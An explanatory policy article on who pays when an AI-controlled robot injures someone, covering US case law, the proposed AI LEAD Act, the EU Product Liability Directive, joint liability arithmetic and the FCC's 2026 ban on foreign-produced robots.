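The closest US case on a model supplier's liability concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

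Garcia argued that Google should answer for another company's app because Google was a "component part manufacturer". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that persuaded the court to let this claim go ahead, including that the underlying model had been "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that it had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. The law firm Winston & Strawn adds that Google allegedly gave the developer access to technical infrastructure that the app needed to run.

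Google argued that the complaint did not identify any Google component in the app or any substantial role for Google in integrating one. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a spokesperson repeated after the ruling that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the decision "historic".

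The ruling was a limited victory because, at this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so the allegations were never tested at trial, including the allegation that Google had supplied a component. The trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

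The ruling would help the guest in Ohio most if the model maker had worked closely with the integrator, because it rests on the exception to the component parts doctrine for suppliers that take part in integration. A model maker that only publishes a model and a manual looks much less like Google as Garcia's complaint describes it.

It is also uncertain whether an American court would treat the model as a product. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Without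 strict liability, the guest would have to show that the model maker was careless, for example because it never tested the model's reaching movements with people nearby.

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents show who has to pay when an AI system causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be.

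### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill, which is before Congress, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. It covers AI that forms part of hardware, so it would apply to a robot's model.

A developer would have to take reasonable care in designing the system and in giving instructions and warnings, and keep any express promise about it. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour in the finished system, which fits the example of the hand and the suitcase fairly well. The developer would also be strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. In a claim about careless design, a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily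 cause accidents of that kind and other causes were not solely responsible. A drifted sensor would be one such cause, so the Ohio guest could still need to know something about what went wrong inside the robot.

The bill has lighter rules for deployers, meaning anyone who operates the system for their own business or for use by somebody else. The hotel would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and must then try to recover the money from the developer. A hotel that uses a foreign model might not expect this liability.

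The bill would require foreign developers to name a permanent US resident as their agent to receive legal papers before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without one from deploying its system. In the Ohio case the model maker is American, so the requirement would matter only if the Chinese hardware maker also counts as a developer. It might, because the bill covers software that uses machine learning to affect actions in the physical world, and Unitree and similar companies supply software that keeps the robot balanced. An agent would make it easier to sue but would not hold money to pay the victim.

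The bill is not law, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A successor is possible, since the Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that may clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

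Other recent proposals would do less for the hotel guest. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to be liable for hacking by AI agents. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, which would not include a broken arm, even a surgeon's.

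### A body the model maker never chose

Model makers have good reasons to object to being held responsible. They often don't choose the robot's body, its speed or the place where it works. The same command can be harmless in a light arm and dangerous in a heavy one, and an arm moving at two metres per second has four times the kinetic energy it has at one. A model maker in California cannot know that a hotel in Ohio has moved its robot closer to the counter.

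The model maker could publish the robot bodies, speeds and surroundings for which it has tested the model, much as car suppliers put their assumptions in writing, and answer only for accidents within those limits. But it could set the limits so narrowly that hardly any customer stays within them. A court would therefore have to compare the limits with the company's advertising. If the company advertises a robot using its model to carry bags through a crowd, it could not credibly claim that the model was meant only for empty rooms.

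Further training by the integrator makes responsibility harder to assign, because the hotel robot's dangerous reach could come from either stage of training. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies a similar test, based on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen how the change would alter the model's behaviour. A model maker that supplies tools for adapting its model to new bodies would struggle to call such an adaptation unforeseeable. The model maker would therefore answer for the fact that the model was adapted, but the integrator may still be at fault if it chose bad training examples.

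### Usage terms and open models

A model maker can also try to avoid liability through its usage terms, for example by forbidding customers to use the model in machines that move near people. Such a ban may be sincere for a general chatbot model that somebody has installed in a robot. The same ban would rule out much of the market for a robot foundation model, although a company could still sell the model and leave its customers to ignore the ban.

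The guest never agreed to these terms, so they do not by themselves take away the guest's claim. They still affect it indirectly, because they are evidence of the use the model maker intended. They may also give the model maker a claim against an integrator that broke them. The AI LEAD Act would cancel terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would help a small integrator that had to accept the model maker's terms. But under the bill, the intended use is inferred from a system's market and distribution only if the developer has not specified one. A developer could therefore specify a narrow use in the small print and sell to everyone, leaving the guest to argue that the forbidden use was a foreseeable misuse.

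Openly released weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, raise a more basic difficulty. Much of the economic case for holding the model maker liable depends on a continuing relationship with customers, which an open release may not create. Anyone can download the weights, so the maker may have no contract with the integrator and may not know the robot exists, as with the Delhi studio that put Google's model into a Unitree body. The maker charges no fee to which it could add €200 to cover accidents. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

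The model maker still chose the training data and decided when to release the model, and those decisions can be careless. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability will miss many open releases because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, while negligence claims can cover them. A company that released a robot model without testing it near people could therefore face a claim even if nobody paid for the download. But the guest would have to prove more than in a strict liability case. If the law were strict for licensed models and lenient for open ones, some companies would probably release their models openly for that reason, and integrators would lose the supplier best able to pay.

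### What liability does to safety testing

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability can discourage model makers from looking for danger, even those with a contract and plenty of money. Suppose the model maker runs 10,000 trials with people near the robot and finds three in which the arm reaches for a person's hand. Its engineers know what to correct, but the test report could become the guest's best evidence in court. A company that never ran the trials has no such report. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, so Ramakrishnan calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

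Liability may give the model maker a reason to know less about its model's defects, which weakens the claim that it should pay because it knows most. But a company that skips testing will also have more accidents, and a jury may consider the lack of testing careless in itself. Strict liability might also reduce the problem, because the company would pay for a defect whether or not it knew of one. Internal tests could still help a victim prove that the design was defective, however.

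Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability and proposes that courts make it easier to prove. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, he would let the jury find the developer careless without further evidence. A robot arm that swings into a guest would seem to qualify, if the model caused the movement. But he thinks AI also urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, with a government body or neutral experts checking that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

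For robot models, such a regulator could have an independent laboratory test each model on several common robot bodies and report the failures to integrators. The model maker could no longer protect itself by not looking for failures, and the integrator in Munich would learn about the suitcase problem before a guest was injured. But the regulator would not pay the surgeon's lost income, and a guest who doesn't know whether the model caused the injury would still have to decide which company to sue.

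## The case for letting the victim claim against any supplier

Supporters of the third answer think the guest in Munich should not lose money by suing the wrong company. The guest could claim the whole €400,000 from any company that is liable for a defect in the robot, but could collect it only once. The liable companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Lawyers call this joint and several liability, or joint liability for short.

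The argument rests on what each side could have done before the accident. The integrator could have checked whether the Chinese hardware maker had any money in Europe, asked the model maker for an indemnity, bought insurance and raised its price to cover the remaining risk. The guest, who only walked up to a reception desk, could have done none of this. If a supplier is bankrupt or out of reach, somebody has to bear its share, and it seems fairer for a company that did business with that supplier to bear it than for the injured guest to.

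Joint liability also helps when the integrator goes bankrupt. If only the integrator is liable, the guest may then get nothing. With joint liability, the guest can claim the full amount from the model maker if the model was defective too. The strongest version of this view is that some company within legal reach should always have to pay, even one that only imported or stored the robot. EU law now comes fairly close to this.

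### The Product Liability Directive, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. The old law already made component makers and importers strictly liable and let victims claim the full sum from any of them, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new directive covers products that enter the EU market, or are first used there, after 8 December 2026. If the Munich hotel received its robot in November, the old rules normally apply.

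Under the new rules, software is a product. A component can be any item built into or connected with a product, "whether tangible or intangible", so the foundation model is a component just as an actuator is. A model maker might argue that a file of weights is data rather than software, but that would probably not help it much, because the definition of a component is broad.

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed others to build in. A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product counts as one. The German integrator is therefore liable for the model and the body as well as its own work.

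Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the integrator, so the guest could also sue the American model maker or the Chinese hardware maker. A component maker can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished robot or from the integrator's instructions. The American component parts doctrine protects suppliers for much the same reason, but the directive clearly requires the supplier to prove this defence.

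Joint liability applies only to companies that are each liable for the damage, so the guest cannot claim against just any supplier. If the integrator set the force limit too high and everything else worked, neither the model's supplier nor the body's is liable. To claim against either of them, the guest needs some evidence that the model or the body was defective, although in some situations the directive lets courts presume a defect or order companies to disclose evidence.

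When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the product's importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative inside the EU liable. The representative is a person or company with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a business, other than a postal or parcel service, that provides at least two of these services for goods it does not own: storing, packing, addressing and dispatching.

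Distributors, such as robot dealers, come last. If the guest cannot identify a liable company in the EU, the guest can ask the dealer to name one or to name its own supplier. A dealer that does neither within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

Suppose the hotel had instead bought a complete humanoid from a Chinese maker's web shop, and a warehouse company in Poland had packed and shipped it. If the maker had no importer or representative in the EU, the guest could claim the €400,000 from the warehouse company, even if that company had never switched the robot on.

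In the original Munich case, the substitutes help the guest less. The integrator bought the Chinese body directly, so it is probably the importer of the body as well as the maker of the robot. The guest's substitute for the hardware maker would then probably be the integrator again. It is less clear who imports a model that the integrator downloads from a server in California. If the integrator is bankrupt and the model maker has no EU representative, the guest may have only two foreign companies to sue. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot get paid, but the directive doesn't require them to.

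### Defences that work and defences that fail

Under the directive, no contract can limit what a liable company owes the guest, and somebody else's mistake does not reduce the sum. If the robot was defective and the hotel had also moved it too close to the counter, the integrator would still owe the full €400,000, although a court could reduce that if the guest had been careless. The hotel is not liable under the directive as long as it only uses the robot, so to claim against it the guest would have to prove fault under ordinary German law.

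A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A model maker that keeps sending new versions to its customers therefore remains open to claims for longer than a gear maker.

The model maker could also raise the development risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It isn't enough that the company itself didn't know. A dangerous reach that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is expensive to find, but 30,000 trials would probably reveal it, so the defence looks weak here. It may not be available in Finland, where the draft law leaves it out, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New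 Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Free models and small software companies

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that a university laboratory publishes for other researchers could well qualify, but a company's free download often won't, because supply in the course of business counts as commercial even if nobody pays. A company that gives away a robot model and sells the computer that runs it would struggle to claim the exemption.

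The exemption protects the people who wrote the software but doesn't cover a company that sells it inside a robot. If the integrator builds a free, exempt model into its product, it is liable to the guest for the model's defects and probably can't recover the compensation from anyone.

A separate rule prevents an integrator from recovering from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the integrator had waived its claim by contract. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies count toward these thresholds, so a subsidiary of a large group would not normally qualify.

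This rule suits a start-up that sells software to a large manufacturer. In the Munich case, however, the integrator has only 30 employees and the model maker is probably far larger. A lawyer could argue that if the directive expressly upholds waivers in favour of small companies, waivers in favour of large ones should be invalid. But the directive leaves recourse largely to national law. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in June 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the rule. The German government thought it unnecessary because contract law already lets companies make such agreements, and it lets large companies do so too.

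### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws. France was still at an early stage, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

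Germany has since joined the first group. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft, and no government bill had reached parliament.

These delays matter because a victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law. If the hotel were across the border in Salzburg and Austria missed the deadline, the guest would probably have to rely on the Austrian act of 1988. The court would have to interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The guest could perhaps also sue the Austrian state for being late, but that would take a second lawsuit.

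The EU has dropped a second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims with claims based on fault, such as a claim against the hotel. The European Commission's proposal, made in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Some politicians still want a specific law. In the Netherlands, Dassen put a motion to parliament in November on a legal framework for harm from AI models (*Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, 2026).

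### How a €120,000 share becomes €380,000

Joint liability settles who pays the guest, but it doesn't ensure that each company pays its share. In an invented example, a court finds the model maker 60% at fault, the integrator 30% and the hardware maker 10%. The integrator has already paid the guest €400,000. The model licence caps what it can recover from the model maker at €20,000, and it can collect nothing from the Chinese hardware maker.

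The integrator's fair share is €120,000. It should recover €240,000 from the model maker and €40,000 from the hardware maker, but it recovers only €20,000 in total. It therefore bears €380,000, more than three times its share.

The integrator bears €260,000 for others, of which €220,000 is due to the cap and €40,000 to the hardware maker being out of reach. In this example, a clause in a contract with a company from a friendly country costs the integrator far more than the rivalry with China does. If a drifted joint sensor were the main cause, the proportions would be reversed.

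However, the integrator would still recover €20,000 and bear €380,000 if the hardware maker were 60% at fault and the model maker 10%. Even an integrator with no fault would bear the same amount, provided the model maker's share of the loss was at least €20,000.

The result depends heavily on which company the guest sues. If the guest sues the model maker and collects, the model maker can demand the integrator's €120,000 share. German law also divides any uncollectable share among the remaining companies, so the integrator would owe about €13,000 of the hardware maker's €40,000.

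| | Share of the fault | Final cost if the guest sues the integrator | Final cost if the guest sues the model maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | €120,000 | €380,000 | about €133,000 |
| Model maker | €240,000 | €20,000 | about €267,000 |
| Hardware maker | €40,000 | €0 | €0 |

The guest has no reason to care about the difference and will probably choose the German company, which is easier to sue. The licence could also require the integrator to cover the model maker's costs if anybody sues over the robot. In that case, the integrator could end up paying nearly everything whichever company the guest sued.

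The integrator could challenge the cap, because German courts often strike out sweeping limits on liability in standard terms, even between businesses. But an American model maker has probably specified its home state's law in the licence, and American courts tend to enforce such caps between companies. A small customer could therefore lose the German protection by accepting the licence.

The cap also weakens the model maker's reason to improve its model. In the earlier example of 2,000 hotel robots, retraining cost €150,000 a year and prevented one €400,000 injury a year. A model maker that expects to pay only €20,000 per injury would save money by not retraining. Joint liability does not correct this if victims nearly always sue the integrator.

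### How American states divide the loss

Many US states have restricted joint liability since the 1980s. In Ohio, a defendant is normally liable for the whole economic loss, such as lost income and medical bills, only if it bears more than half of the fault. Otherwise it owes only its own share, as every defendant does for pain and suffering.

If the guest's loss is entirely economic and the fault is split as above, the model maker owes the Ohio guest the full €400,000 because it bears more than half of the fault (60%). The integrator owes only its own share, €120,000. (A court could complicate this by holding the integrator responsible for the defective model it built in.) But if the jury divides the fault 45%, 35% and 20%, no company bears more than half, so each owes only its own share. The guest then loses the hardware maker's €80,000 if that company cannot be made to pay. A few percentage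 points of fault can therefore change how much the guest recovers in Ohio, while the guest in Munich gets the full sum either way.

Arizona has abolished joint liability for most cases, so each defendant owes only its own share of the damage. In *State Farm v. Premier Manufactured Systems* (2007), the Arizona Supreme Court applied this rule to a strict liability claim over a leaking water filter, which the defendant had assembled using another firm's housing. An integrator in Arizona could rely on this ruling against a guest injured by a defective model. Massachusetts and Maryland still have the traditional rule, so a victim there can collect full damages from any liable defendant.

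Many states also protect sellers that did not make the product. In Ohio, such a seller is generally liable only for its own carelessness or false statements. But it is liable as the manufacturer would be if, among other things, the manufacturer is insolvent or cannot be sued in Ohio. This exception serves much the same purpose as the EU's list of substitutes.

Such an exception helps only if the company counts as a seller. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas swallowed a battery from a remote control that her family bought on Amazon. The listed seller was in China and did not respond to the lawsuit. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote. A year earlier, a California appeals court had ruled the other way in *Bolger v. Amazon.com*, a case about a laptop battery that burned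 a customer. Unitree sells robots through Amazon, so the same question could arise with a humanoid. Under the EU directive, storing and shipping a robot would be enough to make Amazon liable if the foreign manufacturer had no importer or representative in the EU.

### How China treats producers and sellers

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a simpler rule for claims against sellers. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from either its producer or its seller. A guest injured by a defective robot in a Shanghai hotel could therefore go straight to the company that sold the robot, without first asking it to name somebody else. Whichever company pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. Courts can also award punitive damages against a company that knowingly sold a defective product, if the product caused death or serious harm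 to health.

The Code is less helpful to victims claiming against companies further up the supply chain. Its chapter on product liability does not list component makers separately or state that software is a product, so a claim against the company that trained the model would be less certain in China than in the EU. But Chinese robot makers have little reason to find it strange that the EU makes a local seller or importer pay for a distant producer's mistake, because Chinese law treats sellers in much the same way.

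### Making the nearest company pay

The main objection to joint liability is that it tends to fall on the company nearest to the victim, which may not be the one most to blame. In January 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, raised a version of this objection. It expected injured consumers to turn to local businesses first, and it wanted the act to make clear that installing, maintaining or repairing a product does not usually turn a business into its manufacturer. The industry federation BDI, in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), complained more broadly that the reform would upset a balanced system to industry's disadvantage.

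The objection is strongest for companies that cannot make the robot safer. A warehouse in Poland cannot retrain a model or recalibrate a shoulder joint. But it can refuse to ship robots for a maker that has no representative in the EU, or charge that maker more. The EU may accept some unfairness to warehouses because this pressure gives foreign makers a reason to appoint a representative who can answer for them.

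The unfairness to integrators is harder to defend, because the directive could have reduced it at no cost to victims. The directive stops contract terms from limiting the guest's claim, but lets them limit the integrator's claim against its suppliers. A rule that stopped large suppliers from capping that claim in injury cases would cut the integrator's cost in the invented case from €380,000 to €160,000, or slightly less if the model maker also had to bear part of the hardware maker's share. The guest would still receive €400,000. Large model makers would raise their licence fees, but they would also have a reason to pay for retraining.

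Insurance would deal with much of the rest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one robot in 1,000 causes an injury like the surgeon's during its working life. An integrator that sells 20 robots a year would face such a claim about once in 50 years. The average cost is only €380 per robot, but a single claim could bankrupt the company. An insurer that covers many integrators can take on that risk for a modest annual premium, once it has enough accident data.

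These figures also suggest that joint liability will not drive integrators away from suppliers that no court can reach. Even if an integrator could never recover anything from a Chinese hardware maker, the risk would add at most €400 to the average cost of a robot. The price gap between a Unitree G1 and a Boston Dynamics Atlas is hundreds of times larger, so most integrators would still buy the cheaper hardware.

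## The case for keeping rival countries' robots out

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but it does little to stop a company whose government orders it to do harm. If China's government ordered the hardware maker to send an update that made every robot of one model swing its arms at the same moment, a court judgment years later would not undo the injuries or deter that government. Some governments and security experts therefore want to keep rival countries' robots out of the market.

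An attack would also be much harder to insure than ordinary accidents, which tend to happen one at a time. If a hostile command made each of the 2,000 hotel robots in the earlier example injure one person on the same day, the cost would be €800 million, compared with €400,000 in an ordinary year. Insurers often exclude acts of war, and few integrators could pay even a small part of that sum.

Inspecting robots at the border gives limited protection because a networked robot can receive new software afterwards. Storing their data in the United States helps against spying, but doesn't stop a maker from sending commands, withholding updates or switching the robots off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) makes this argument and adds that acting early is far cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. The United States has already had to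 replace Chinese equipment from Huawei and ZTE in its telephone networks.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes three incidents among the US government's evidence. In early 2026 a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their live camera feeds and maps of people's homes. A September 2025 exploit, which reportedly affected Unitree's robots, let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots that gave remote users full control.

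These incidents show that remote takeover is a realistic danger. But the first two involved security flaws, which American robots can have too. Only the backdoor suggests that a maker may have deliberately kept access to its robots, and even that is uncertain.

### Which robots the US ban covers

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices give off radio waves and need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the list cannot get this authorisation.

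The FCC cannot add equipment on its own initiative. It acted on 28 July, a day after a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent it a formal determination. The two main risks given in the public notice from the FCC (2026) are dependence on foreign suppliers and cyberattacks that might let someone spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. The robot must be able to move around on the ground, work at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) together with any docking station. It must also have three things:

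- a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
- software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation, whether the software runs on the robot or elsewhere

The definition expressly counts model weights as part of this software. A humanoid robot in a hotel easily meets all these conditions, and so do many robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

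The entry excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed robots for industrial or medical use. Other rules cover some of these, including drones, which have their own entry on the list. The ban also wouldn't cover a Chinese robot arm bolted to the hotel's reception desk, because it cannot move around, even though it could injure a guest as easily as a mobile robot could.

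The ban applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using them, according to the agency's fact sheet (FCC, 2026). *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Unitree has told investors its main existing products remain authorised (Ma, 2026). So an American hotel can still buy a newly built Unitree G1.

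This is a problem for the security argument, because the robots that researchers have already shown to be vulnerable may stay on sale. In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Adam Chan, national security counsel to the FCC's chairman, defends the delay by saying that it gives industry several years to adapt and that today's robots will probably be obsolete in five years. The FCC can also ban further imports of authorised models, as it did in June 2026 for equipment it had listed in 2024 or earlier.

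### The origin test on a $30,000 robot

A robot counts as "foreign-produced", whether or not it is Chinese, unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the US government wrote for its own purchases. To qualify as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029, according to Cooley (2026) and several other law firms, although K&L Gates gives 70%.

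Suppose an integrator in Ohio builds a robot from $30,000 of components. More than $19,500 of those components must be domestic through 2028, and more than $22,500 from 2029. With $20,000 of American parts and $10,000 of Chinese actuators, the robot passes now, at 67% domestic. In 2029 it would fail unless the integrator replaced more than $2,500 of the Chinese actuators with American ones.

A complete Chinese body makes the test much harder to pass. If the body costs $16,000, about the starting price of a G1, the integrator would have to add more than $29,700 of American components. Few integrators could add that much and still sell a cheap robot.

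It is unclear whether every robot must pass the component test. The Buy American rules waive it for commercially available off-the-shelf products, and Morgan Lewis mentions the waiver in its account of the robot ban. If the waiver applies, a factory in Ohio could build a mass-market robot entirely from Chinese parts. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks it doesn't apply, because the waiver concerns government "acquisitions" while the Covered List concerns imports and sales. K&L Gates reports that the FCC's published answers require more than 65% American components, which seems to support the stricter reading.

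Whether a robot counts as foreign-produced under the test depends on where its hardware is made. Its model weights help determine whether it is an advanced robotic device, but where they were trained does not make it foreign-produced. A robot with a Chinese foundation model can therefore pass if its factory and enough of its parts are American.

The model's price might matter, but it is unclear from the law firms' explanations whether a software licence counts as a component cost. Suppose the integrator with $20,000 of American parts and $10,000 of Chinese ones also pays $10,000 per robot for a Chinese model. The robot passes if the licence doesn't count, but if it does, the domestic share falls from 67% to 50% and the robot fails. With a free Chinese model, the robot would pass either way.

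### Waymo's American driving system in a Chinese vehicle

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* contrasts the FCC's approach with the Commerce Department's rule for connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. The vehicle rule depends on links to China or Russia, such as ownership or control of a supplier, and not simply on where a factory is. It covers software for connectivity and automated driving from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware from model year 2030.

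Waymo, the American robotaxi company, is a good test of this approach. It fits its own sensors, computers and driving software to electric vehicles that Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, builds in China. Waymo has said the vehicles arrive without equipment that could send data back to the manufacturer. If so, the parts that drive the vehicle and connect it to the outside are not Chinese, and the rule does not ban a Chinese chassis or seats as such. It is unclear how the rule applies to Zeekr, however, because it also restricts sales of connected vehicles by Chinese-controlled manufacturers. The answer may depend largely on whether Zeekr is selling a connected vehicle or only a base that Waymo turns into one.

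The two approaches can give opposite results for the same robot. The table compares the FCC's rule for new models with what would probably happen if the Commerce Department's approach applied to robots. In every case in the table, the connectivity equipment has no Chinese or Russian links, and no Chinese-controlled company sells the finished robot.

| New robot | FCC's robot rule | Commerce Department's approach |
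|---|---|---|
| American model, body and robot made in China | Barred without special approval | Probably allowed |
| Chinese model, body and robot made in the US | Allowed if enough parts are American | Barred |
| American model, body and robot made in Germany | Barred without special approval | Allowed |

The Commerce Department's approach better addresses the fear of a hostile government because it focuses on who controls the software and the connection, but it would be harder to apply to humanoids. Unitree supplies the software that keeps its robots balanced, so a robot would still run Chinese software after an American company installed its own AI model. The company would also have to replace the low-level controller or inspect it after every update.

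Adam Chan prefers the FCC's blunt rule because a more precise one may take years to write, and a regulator that names particular companies has to keep adding new ones. In his words, "the simple and stupid policy is the best policy". The FCC's rule took effect immediately, but it doesn't cover the Chinese model in the second row of the table.

### Approvals, court challenges and the GUARD Act

Makers of foreign-produced robots can ask the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to approve a particular robot or class of robots. They must apply by 1 January 2028, and the department's decision is final. The application includes the names of the company's owners and of the companies responsible for software updates, a list of components with their countries of origin, and a dated plan to manufacture in the United States.

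The first approvals, on 9 September 2026, went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Chinese makers have much poorer prospects. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that an applicant that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, even if it promises to build a US factory.

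In October, the FCC also made its first exception allowing a company to change the hardware of a robot it had authorised before the ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Makers of such robots already had a temporary waiver for some software updates.

A court challenge would be slow. An FCC bureau made the decision to add robots to the Covered List, and the agency has argued in other litigation that a challenger must ask the full Commission to review such a decision before going to court. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason the government finds the list attractive. In early August, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, noted that the Chinese drone maker DJI was suing the FCC but that nobody had yet sued over the robot entry. Nobody seems to have challenged the entry since.

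A narrower ban before Congress, the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment (GUARD) Act, would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China. The House passed it on 22 July as part of its annual defence bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb. To become law, it still needs the Senate's agreement and either the president's signature or a veto override.

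The FCC's entry does not affect sales to the federal government. The GUARD Act would fill part of that gap, but Cleary Gottlieb expects it to have little practical effect because other purchasing rules already restrict what the military can buy. The Act would not apply to a hotel's robot.

### Allied robots, Chinese parts and protectionism

Many critics accept that a hostile government could misuse a robot but object to a ban that also covers allies. A robot that the German integrator builds in Munich counts as foreign-produced, just like one from Hangzhou. German or Japanese parts also count against an American integrator just as Chinese ones do. Sidley points out that the Defense Department's purchasing rules give credit for parts from certain partner countries, but the FCC did not adopt that approach.

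Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade group CCIA, argues that equipment from close allies does not raise the same security concerns. CCIA estimates that the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost US companies and consumers $4.4 billion over five years. That estimate covers other products as well as robots, and many CCIA members sell technology that such rules could affect.

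Adam Chan answers that companies in allied countries can apply for approval for free, and that reviews of other products have taken only a few weeks. Husqvarna's approval suggests that the approval process can work. But a trustworthy German company must also submit a plan to move production to the United States, which has little to do with whether its robots are secure.

Semafor reports that many American robot makers use Chinese components or do some assembly abroad, so the ban could also keep their new models off the market. Andrew Kang, who runs the robot investment company RoboStrategy, told Semafor that the limits are "almost impossible to solve for in the short term". But Evan Beard of Standard Bots, an American robot-arm maker with a mostly American supply chain, welcomed the ban and said customers were already calling.

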